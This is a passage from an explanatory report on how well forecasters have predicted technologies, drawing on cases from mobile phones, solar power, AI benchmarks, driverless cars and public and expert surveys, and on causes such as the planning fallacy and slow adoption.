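The 900,000 figure is better supported than its attribution to McKinsey. Later accounts disagree even about what McKinsey was forecasting. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* gives 900,000 as the worldwide figure, and its title refers to smartphones, which did not exist at the time. The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia, writing in the mid-1990s, credit the forecast to AT&T's Bell Labs. Covell's *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc* traces it to projections that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission, where the cable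 television entrepreneur Craig McCaw found them in 1981. McKinsey could have produced the figure for AT&T, which then filed it, but neither Sheth and Sisodia nor Covell mentions McKinsey.

McCaw thought the 900,000 subscribers AT&T forecast would be an attractive market. He began buying licences when they cost about $4.50 for each person living in the area, and used AT&T's figures to persuade banks to lend him more. By 1989 he was paying $350 a person. AT&T gave up its own mobile networks when the government broke up the company in 1984, and bought McCaw's business ten years later for $11.5 billion. The low forecast can't be the only reason for AT&T's mistake, since McCaw used the same number and decided to invest.

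A more clearly sourced forecast dates from 1984, when Donald Porter, marketing director of the phone company Telephone and Data Systems, predicted "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century". According to RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008), this seemed boastful when fewer than 50,000 people had signed up, though many in the industry agreed with him. The United States had about 680,000 cellular subscribers by the end of 1986, twice as many as a year earlier. If the number had kept doubling each year, it would have passed AT&T's forecast for 2000 during 1987.

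These forecasters were probably picturing a different product. In 1983 a handset was the size and weight of a brick and cost $3,000, and service cost more than $100 a month, so most customers were business people. A decade later, Sheth and Sisodia found that basic handsets cost less than $100 and that many companies gave them away with a contract. By 1994, slightly more customers used their phones for personal reasons than for business.

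Forecasts improved once this change was visible. In 1995 the consultancy EMCI predicted 80 million American users of cellular phones and a newer type of mobile service combined by 2000, according to RCR Wireless News' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*. That was still too low, but only by about a fifth to a quarter, depending on which subscriber count is right.

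Mobile phones spread faster than forecast, but they did not become available sooner. According to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, AT&T first asked for radio frequencies for a city-wide mobile system in 1947, and regulators did not approve cellular networks until 1981. A 1947 prediction that people would be using these networks within ten years would have been far too optimistic.

### Solar power

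For about two decades, the main projections for solar power in the annual *World Energy Outlook* were far too low. The report is published by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy.

| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 gigawatts installed in total by 2020 | 402 gigawatts by the end of 2017 |
| 2010 | About 85 gigawatts in total by 2017 | 402 gigawatts |
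| 2018 | New installations falling to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 | 593 gigawatts installed in 2024 alone |

The projection made in 2000 comes from Energy Bulletin, the one made in 2010 from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), and the one made in 2018 from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how the error recurred. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. Instead, they grew from about 99 gigawatts in 2017 to 593 in 2024, or roughly 29% a year. When installations are growing, a projection that holds them level falls further behind every year, even if its starting point is right.

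The agency replies that the *Outlook* contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". Its main scenario shows what would happen under the policies governments have adopted or announced. If governments later do more for solar power, as China did, the scenario's solar figures will be too low even if its model is perfect. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* says that the current version, the Stated Policies Scenario, gives "a sense of the energy sector's direction of travel", based on market data and technology costs as well as policies.

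This defence is good against anyone who treats a single scenario as a promise, but less convincing as an explanation for twenty years of errors in the same direction, because solar panels were getting cheaper whatever governments did. A critic quoted in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that the agency could excuse any error by saying the scenario was not a forecast, and that outsiders could not see how the model worked.

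The agency also publishes five-year forecasts, which the defence does not cover. In 2016 the campaign group Energy Watch Group, cited by RenewEconomy, calculated that the latest one implied solar installations would peak that year. PV Tech wrote in *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) that the agency's market forecasts should carry a warning.

Some critics suspect political motives. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, told DW that the IEA reflects its member governments' commitment to fossil fuels. But commercial forecasters with no such commitment also predicted too little growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120–125 gigawatts a year through 2024, about a fifth of what the world installed in 2024.

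Gabriel Lopez and two colleagues at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The agency has become much more optimistic about solar power. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the 2024 edition projects solar generation to quadruple by 2030 and solar to become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. The agency's earlier underestimates don't show that these projections are also too low.

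### AI benchmarks

The best evidence that forecasters underestimated AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in the subjects of the questions and others "superforecasters", who had earned the name through their accuracy in earlier forecasting. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these were about what AI systems would achieve on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading:

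| Test | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A 2.3% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. One such surprise could be bad luck, and the four results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. Even so, it is hard to excuse the superforecasters for giving the actual outcomes an average probability of less than 10%.

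Forecasters had already made the same mistake in smaller contests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and the actual scores were far higher than they expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that when he repeated the exercise for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

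The people in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 600,000, but the true figure was about 10,000.

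The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from specialists tending to expect a lot of progress in their own field. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

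Forecasts for a single year have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, where several measures would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
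| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and slightly too optimistic about software. OpenAI announced much better scores on both while the survey was open, which gave them some help. Although the forecasters were unusually optimistic, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion.

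Progress in mathematics then sped up further. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In November 2026, sixteen months after the olympiad result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was produced with AI. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859.

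### Earlier AI forecasts and Brooks's record

For most of the history of AI, forecasters expected advances too early rather than too late. In 1957 two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. The theorem was also decades late, even if one counts the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that a program solved in 1996.

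Kurzweil was too optimistic even about computer hardware, which improved very quickly. He expected the rate of exponential growth to keep rising. Luu, who followed the industry at the time, recalls that chip engineers already knew this could not last. Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% accurate, compared with the 86% Kurzweil claims.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that researchers would already have published papers about it. Large language models became the big thing in 2023, and their key paper dates from 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) counted the prediction as a success.

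Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the advance would be language models. In January 2021 he dismissed GPT-3, an early large language model, writing that its rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of GPT-3. In January 2023 he predicted that the novelty of such models would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. Language models are also a form of deep learning, so on a strict reading they aren't "beyond" it.

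Brooks appears to have been wrong in predicting that, by 2020, the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. He marked the forecast as correct, citing an Economist article that said people were starting to understand AI's limitations. But the article's point about limitations didn't amount to saying that the era was over, and deep learning went on to produce its biggest successes.

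Brooks judged that he had been too optimistic about at least one AI product. He had expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repetitive patterns. In January 2026 he wrote that language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. He judged himself strictly, since popular chatbots could by then save notes about their users and refer to them in later conversations.

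### What the fast cases have in common

Solar panels and mobile phones are small products that factories make by the million, so manufacturers get many chances to improve the design and cut the cost, as SpaceX did by launching Falcon 9 hundreds of times. Buyers can also start small. A family can put a few panels on a roof, and a phone company can open a network in one city and add transmitters as customers sign up.

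The IEA's 2010 projections covered both solar and nuclear power. They put nuclear capacity at 470 gigawatts by the end of 2017, a third more than the actual 353, while their solar figure was too low by a factor of almost five. Nuclear plants are large and take many years to build, so their builders get far fewer chances to learn. Public opposition and cheap gas also held nuclear power back, so the size of the plants can't explain the whole difference.

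AI companies can spread a product even more easily because, once they have trained a model, they can offer it over the internet to people who already own a phone or a computer. Nobody needs a licence to ask a chatbot for help with an essay, and a wrong answer is usually harmless. A self-driving car also relies on machine learning, but it needs permission to use the road and can kill someone if it fails. This helps explain why AI reached a gold-medal standard in mathematics while driverless taxis still served only a few cities.

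Legal obstacles can delay a technology without slowing its later growth. American regulators held up cellular phones for more than thirty years, but Sheth and Sisodia report that cellular service reached 10 million customers only nine years after it began. Fax machines took 22 years and ordinary telephones 38.

Money helped in all three cases. McCaw borrowed billions for phone licences, governments subsidised solar panels, and investors paid for the computers that train AI models. But Meta also spent billions on virtual worlds, and air-taxi companies raised billions, so heavy investment is a poor predictor of how quickly a technology will mature.

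3D television had nearly all of these advantages, but too little demand. Demand for mobile phones was visible decades before the first cellular network opened. The old car-phone systems could carry only about 40 calls at a time in a whole city. Their waiting lists were long, and some people moved further down as doctors and other priority customers were added ahead of them.

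## Have experts forecast technology better than the public?

Few researchers have asked experts and the public the same question about what technology will achieve by a given date and then scored both groups, so nobody has shown which group forecasts better. Most of the evidence comes from separate surveys with different wording. It suggests that ordinary Americans were less wrong about driverless cars than people in the technology industry, but made large mistakes about medicine.

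The word "expert" covers three groups. Specialists study or build a technology. Executives sell it; they know their company's plans but have reasons to sound confident. Practised forecasters may know little about the technology, but they have made many forecasts and seen how they scored. The groups overlap, since a physicist who founds a fusion company is both a specialist and an executive. Their records still differ. Car executives missed nearly all their predicted dates for self-driving cars, while specialists and practised forecasters were about equally accurate overall in the 2022 forecasting tournament that included questions about AI.

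### What Americans in 1998 expected of 2025

In 1998 Gallup and USA Today telephoned 1,055 Americans and asked them about life in 2025, as CNN's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here’s what they got right* (2025) recounts. Evans and Saad, in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, give the answers, seven of which concern technology or medicine:

| By 2025 | Share who expected it | What happened |
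|---|---|---|
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | No, though drugs control it |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | No |
| Online shopping replaces shops | 56% | No, though it is common |
| Widespread remote work | 52% | Yes |
| Mass transport largely replaces cars | 38% | No |
| Ordinary Americans travel in space | 29% | No |

If the majority view counts as the group's forecast, the public was right about three of the seven and too optimistic about the other four. The respondents did better on questions outside technology. Most correctly expected a Black president, legal gay marriage and a deadly new disease, though most also wrongly expected a woman president.

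*Prediction vs reality*, a report by the market research firm GWI, compares many old predictions about 2025 with GWI's own surveys and other data. GWI rates the 1998 respondents among the most successful forecasters and says that groups of experts and chief executives had a terrible record. But GWI does not explain how it scored them, and the groups answered different questions. Predicting whether the country will elect a Black president is easier than predicting which device will replace the smartphone. The best individual forecaster GWI found, a scientist with a blog, stood out for correctly naming things that would not change.

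### Forecasts for 2050 and 2064

Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010) asked 1,546 adults whether various things would definitely or probably happen within 40 years. Its *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) asked 1,001 adults about the next 50 years. Neither deadline has passed, but some of the answers can already be compared with events.

| Asked | Development | Share who expected it | Position in December 2026 |
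|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Computers converse like humans | 81% | Yes, at least in short typed conversations |
| 2010 | A cure for cancer | 71% | No |
| 2010 | Artificial limbs work better than natural ones | 66% | No |
| 2010 | Astronauts land on Mars | 63% | No |
| 2010 | Ordinary people travel in space | 53% | Only a few, mostly rich |
| 2014 | Laboratories grow custom organs for transplant | 81% | Not for organs such as hearts or livers |
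| 2014 | Computers make art as well as humans do | 51% | Arguably yes |
| 2014 | Scientists can teleport objects | 39% | No |
| 2014 | Long-term colonies in space | 33% | No |
| 2014 | Humans control the weather | 19% | No |

College graduates were more sceptical than other people about some developments, but not all. In 2010 they were less likely than others to expect a Mars landing (57% against 67%) or to think that brain scans would reveal people's thoughts (31%, against 50% of those who had not attended college). That caution still looks reasonable. In 2014, however, people who had attended college were slightly more likely than the public as a whole to expect laboratory-grown organs (85% against 81%). That year, 59% of graduates said that computers would not match human art within 50 years, but about a decade later people in blind tests often had trouble telling AI pictures from human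 ones. College graduates aren't specialists, but superforecasters made a similar mistake about AI.

### When driverless cars will come, and who wants to ride in one

Polls about driverless cars often mix forecasts with preferences. Someone can expect the cars to be widespread by 2030 and still refuse to ride in one.

The public was fairly cautious about when driverless cars would arrive. In May 2017, Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults when most vehicles on the road would be driverless. Only 9% said in less than 10 years, 56% said in 10 to 49 years, and 8% said never (*Americans’ attitudes toward driverless vehicles*). A year later, Gallup asked 1,503 adults when driverless cars would be "commonly used" in the United States, a lower threshold. Within five years was the answer of 19%, and another 34% said in six to ten. The 19% were wrong, because in April 2023 the cars were carrying passengers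 in only a few cities. The ten-year deadline is April 2028.

Gallup repeated the question in October 2025. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that the share expecting driverless cars to be in common use within five years had risen to 31%. But the share who would own or lease one was still 19%, and fewer people than in 2018 thought that roads would be safest with only driverless cars.

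Willingness to ride also depends on the wording. In Pew's surveys, 48% of respondents said they would ride in a driverless car in 2014 and 44% in 2017, while AutoInformed quotes another Pew survey in which 37% said so. A Brookings survey found only 21% willing to ride in a self-driving car, which Brookings compared with a Reuters/Ipsos poll from January 2018 in which 27% were comfortable with the idea. In 2025 the motoring organisation AAA asked about trust instead, and only 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, according to Kelley Blue Book.

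A taxi service can grow even if most people are reluctant to use it. In Gallup (2018), 52% said they would never want to use a driverless car, while 9% wanted to use one as soon as regulators had certified it. That 9% is more than 20 million adults, far more than Waymo can carry.

Surveys produce inconsistent results even on simple questions about experience. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) is based on a February survey. In a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March, Batur and Pendyala found that about 7% said they had. The previous October, 10% told Gallup they had. That would be over 25 million people, more than the number of rides Waymo had given by then, so some were probably thinking of cars with a driver at the wheel.

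### The World Economic Forum's 21 milestones

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked people when 21 technological milestones would occur. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) describes the 816 respondents as executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector, but its *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015) says they also included academics and young people. The published results don't separate these groups, so they can't show whether specialists did better than executives.

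The table shows the share of people who expected each milestone within ten years and whether it had been reached by the end of 2025. "Partly" means the milestone was nearly reached or was met under one reasonable interpretation.

| Milestone | Expected by 2025 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Partly | Connected watches are common, clothes are not |
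| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | Missed | Free accounts have limits, and a quarter of people were offline |
| 1 trillion sensors online | 89.2% | Missed | Only about 20 billion connected objects, besides phones and computers |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Partly | Robots fill prescriptions, but human pharmacists are still responsible |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% | Missed | Smart glasses sell in millions, while billions of people wear glasses |
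| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | Partly | About three-quarters were online |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Partly | Small numbers of partly printed vehicles |
| A government replaces its census with big data | 82.9% | Partly | Some use official registers instead |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | Missed | None on sale |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 81.1% | Missed | Far below 5% |
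| 90% of the population use smartphones | 80.7% | Partly | True of adults in some countries, not of the world |
| 90% of the population have regular internet access | 78.8% | Missed | About three-quarters |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | Missed | About 0.001% |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | Missed | None |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Missed | AI helps, but people still run the audits |
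| A government collects tax via a blockchain | 73.1% | Met | Ohio let businesses pay in bitcoin in 2018 |
| Appliances and devices take over half of home internet traffic | 69.9% | Missed | Video takes far more |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | Missed | Private cars dominate |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Partly | True of Thimphu, but not because of technology |
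| Blockchains hold 10% of world GDP | 57.9% | Missed | About 3%, counting all cryptocurrencies |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | Met | Kazakhstan's state investment fund gave one a vote in 2025 |

Of the 21 milestones, two were met, seven were partly met and twelve were missed. A majority of respondents expected each one by 2025 except the AI board member, which did happen.

Several grades are debatable because the Forum's wording was loose. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, had more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights well before 2015, but the Forum meant a "smart city" that no longer needed lights, and Thimphu has police officers directing traffic instead. Denmark replaced its traditional census with population registers in 1981, and American hospitals already had robots filling prescriptions before the survey. Ohio's tax payments went through a company that converted the bitcoin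 to dollars, so a strict scorer could reject that prediction too. A generous scorer could accept the prediction about audits, since auditors now use AI for parts of their work.

The forecast that 10% of American cars would be driverless was too high by a factor of about 10,000. Ten percent would be about 26 million cars, and Waymo had roughly 2,500 at the end of 2025. Only 1% of respondents thought the milestone would never happen, and the others gave an average date of 2026, which is also wrong.

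The respondents were much worse at predicting how far a technology would spread than whether a first example would appear. Eight of the milestones were first examples, and six of those were met or partly met. The other thirteen required a technology to reach a certain number or share, and none was fully met. Yet an average of 79% of respondents expected these thirteen by 2025, compared with 74% for the first examples. They seem to have underestimated how long a technology takes to go from demonstration to mass adoption.

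Treating each share as a probability gives a rough Brier score. The Forum's respondents score 0.38 if the partly met milestones count as met, and 0.59 if they count as missed. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The public's seven answers from 1998 score 0.26, but this doesn't show that the public knew more, because the 1998 respondents were much more divided than the Forum's, and a group that is split almost evenly scores about 0.25 whatever happens.

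Driverless cars allow a closer but imperfect comparison. Answers to Gallup's 2018 poll imply that between 19% and 53% of the public expected the cars to be common by the end of 2025, while 78% of respondents to the Forum's survey expected them to reach a tenth of the fleet. The public was less wrong, but it had three more years of information, and Gallup called people a few weeks after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

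### AI experts and the public

The largest recent comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 and asked both groups many of the same questions. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so they are mostly specialists, though some work for companies that sell AI.

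None of the questions asked when something would happen. Many asked about the next 20 years, so the answers can't be fully scored until 2044. The closest to forecasts are these, from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*:

| Within 20 years | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
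| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| AI very likely makes people more productive | 17% | 74% |

Even these predictions will be hard to score. Statistics will show how many truck drivers there are in 2044, but not how many there would have been without AI. Pew also asked whether AI would think on its own. About 40% of the public thought it would, while 48% of the experts thought it unlikely. Without a definition of thinking, the two groups could still disagree in 2044 about who was right.

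Other questions measured hopes and fears. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24%. These answers can't be right or wrong in the way a predicted date can, but they may affect the forecasts. People who have built careers on AI have reasons to believe it will be useful. They also know more about what it can do than about how employers will respond, and a forecast about jobs depends just as much on employers' responses.

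### Tetlock's evidence on expert judgment

The best-known evidence against experts concerns politics and economics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. People often summarise this, as GWI does, by saying that experts lose to dart-throwing chimpanzees.

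In Tetlock's closest comparison between experts and the public, the experts clearly beat undergraduates who had read short briefings on the same subjects. But specialists did no better than well-informed people from other fields. How the experts thought mattered more than specialist knowledge, since those who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

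Tetlock later recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments. The best of them, called superforecasters, continued to outperform the rest in later years, so practised forecasters can beat other members of the public. But the volunteers were better educated than average, and most of the questions closed within about a year.

Evidence on longer horizons is scarce. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, covering up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This may be because a weapons programme takes years and goes through technical stages that a specialist can follow, while a state can break up within months. Fusion plants and new aircraft also go through such stages, so specialists may be better at forecasting them too,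 at least at judging how much work is left.

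## Why are forecast dates so often too early?

When people predict when a technology will arrive, they tend to assume that the work will go to plan, and they often treat the first success as the arrival. Many also benefit from naming an early date. There is good evidence for each of these causes, but some technologies arrived on time or early even though the same causes were present.

### The planning fallacy

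The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students in Canada who were finishing their honours theses. An interviewer phoned the students and asked for three predictions of when they would hand in the thesis: the most accurate date they could give, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

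| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they understate the delay. Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case date. The predictions were still informative, because students who named later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

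To check whether the students had only been telling the interviewer what they hoped, Buehler and colleagues asked 101 students to predict when they would finish everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average the students were 74% certain that they would finish their academic work by the date they gave, but only 37% did. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as overoptimistic as the rest.

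In another experiment, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about what might go wrong. When students explained why earlier projects had run late, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to happen again.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already described this way of thinking in 1977. *Intuitive Prediction* distinguished an "internal approach", which concentrates on the details of the project, from an "external approach", which uses how long such projects usually take. Psychologists now call these the inside view and the outside view.

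In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli schools. After about a year, the members wrote down how much longer they would need, and their guesses centred on two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, about similar teams. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Although Fox already knew this, his own guess had been much like everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish.

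Students' essays are very different from fusion plants, but Kahneman and Tversky cite a study that found the same bias in engineers estimating how long power station repairs would take. A more serious limitation is that the planning fallacy concerns only people's own projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish, the observers overestimated the time. The planning fallacy therefore can't explain why independent market researchers expected 3D television to spread so fast.

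### Many steps, all on time

Kahneman and Tversky also explained why a detailed plan can mislead the person who made it. A building will open late if the materials don't arrive, the workers strike or the weather is unusually bad. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur may be high.

Suppose an air-taxi company has to finish its aircraft, certify it, open a factory, prepare landing sites and train pilots. If each of these five steps independently has an 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is:

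0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If five teams each tell a manager that they will "very probably" be ready, the manager should still expect the project to be late.

In practice, the steps are rarely independent. A shortage of money, for example, can delay all of them at once. The result then depends on how much of the risk they share:

| Assumption | Chance that all five steps are on time |
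|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 33% |
| There is a 10% chance of a shared problem that delays every step | 50% |
| One shared cause decides whether every step is on time | 80% |

Each step has an 80% chance of being on time in all three rows. For this to hold in the middle row, each step must be on time in 8 out of 9 cases when the shared problem doesn't occur, so the chance that all five are on time is 0.9 × (8/9)⁵, or about 50%. Shared causes raise this chance because more of the delays fall in the same attempts. But they also raise the chance that all five steps are late, from 0.03% if the steps are independent to about 10% in the middle row.

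This improvement is real only if the teams included the shared problem in their estimates. A team that certifies aircraft probably won't consider whether the company will run out of money. If each team's 80% applies only when the shared problem doesn't occur, the chance for all five falls to 0.9 × 33%, or about 29%.

By contrast, success becomes more likely when developers try several approaches and need only one to work. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance, there is a 67% chance that at least one will work. In early 2020, for example, American officials spoke of developing a Covid-19 vaccine in 12 to 18 months, which many specialists considered optimistic. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine in December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Many teams had worked on different designs, and governments had paid for factories before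 anyone knew which vaccines would work, so steps that normally happen in sequence took place at the same time.

Other steps are hard to schedule at all. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. They think people are fairly good at predicting grind, at least for projects they aren't involved in. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, and they note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. A plan that needs an insight can therefore be wrong by decades, although insights can also come surprisingly early.

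### From the first success to wide use

According to University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take*, some energy engineering students there guess that a new technology of their own would take eight to ten years to commercialise fully. The historical record suggests it would take much longer.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, studied 13 successful technologies, including wind power, LED lights, mobile phones and the car. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the point when the number in use, or the installed capacity, reached 20% of its highest level in a leading market.

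| | Years from invention to wide use |
|---|---|
| Shortest (LCD television) | 20 |
| Median of nine consumer and other end-use products | 27 |
| Median of all 13 | 32 |
| Median of four ways to generate electricity | 43 |
| Longest (the car) | 69 |

The median time from invention to market was 18 years, and the median time from market to wide use was also 18 years. A forecaster who correctly predicts the year of the first sale, but describes it as the year the product will be in wide use, would typically be about 18 years too early.

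These figures depend on the definitions. The car's 69 years run from 1885 to 1954, but Americans already owned more than 20 million cars by 1929, so most people would say it was in wide use long before 1954. The number of cars kept growing, which raised the level that counted as 20%. For solar power, the count starts with a Bell Laboratories cell in 1954, though scientists had established the underlying effect in the 1870s. Gross and colleagues also left out technologies that failed. Someone with a new invention can't know that it will succeed, so 32 years is too optimistic an estimate for inventions in general.

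Brooks thinks that many forecasters confuse the speeds of research ideas, publicity, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy. People who have watched one of these move quickly expect the same of the others.

Deployment is slower than a demonstration suggests, partly because products have to work reliably. A machine that fails on 3% of its trips still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test trips without a failure, so a product can perform perfectly in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to sell. The company also has to learn to mass-produce something that experts built by hand. Even then, certification can delay the product, as it has for air taxis, or demand can be weak, as it was for 3D television. New kinds of power station spread especially slowly because owners seldom replace the old ones early.

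Some technologies have spread much faster. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* summarises work by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, who collected ten energy transitions that took between 1 and 16 years and together affected almost a billion people. They include France's move to nuclear electricity and the Netherlands' move to natural gas. According to a reply to Sovacool that Gross and colleagues cite, the fast transitions generally involved simple replacements, technologies already used in other markets, or large and obvious benefits. In those cases, much of the slow work was done before the measured period began. Efficient gas-fired power stations went from market to wide use in Britain in five years, but engineers had invented the technology in 1949.

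The fastest case, Germany's V-2 missile, is also the least encouraging, because its speed depended on conditions that a company selling passenger flights can't match. Germany first used the missile in September 1944 and, by Brooks's count, fired 3,172 of them in the remaining eight months of the war. The army was the only customer, no regulator had to approve the missile, and failures were acceptable. Concentration camp prisoners built the missiles, and thousands of them died.

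### Who gains from an early date

The sociologists Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises about a technology help its developers attract money and attention and coordinate their work. The people who make the promises often benefit at once, for example through a higher share price. If the technology fails years later, investors, patients and governments bear most of the losses.

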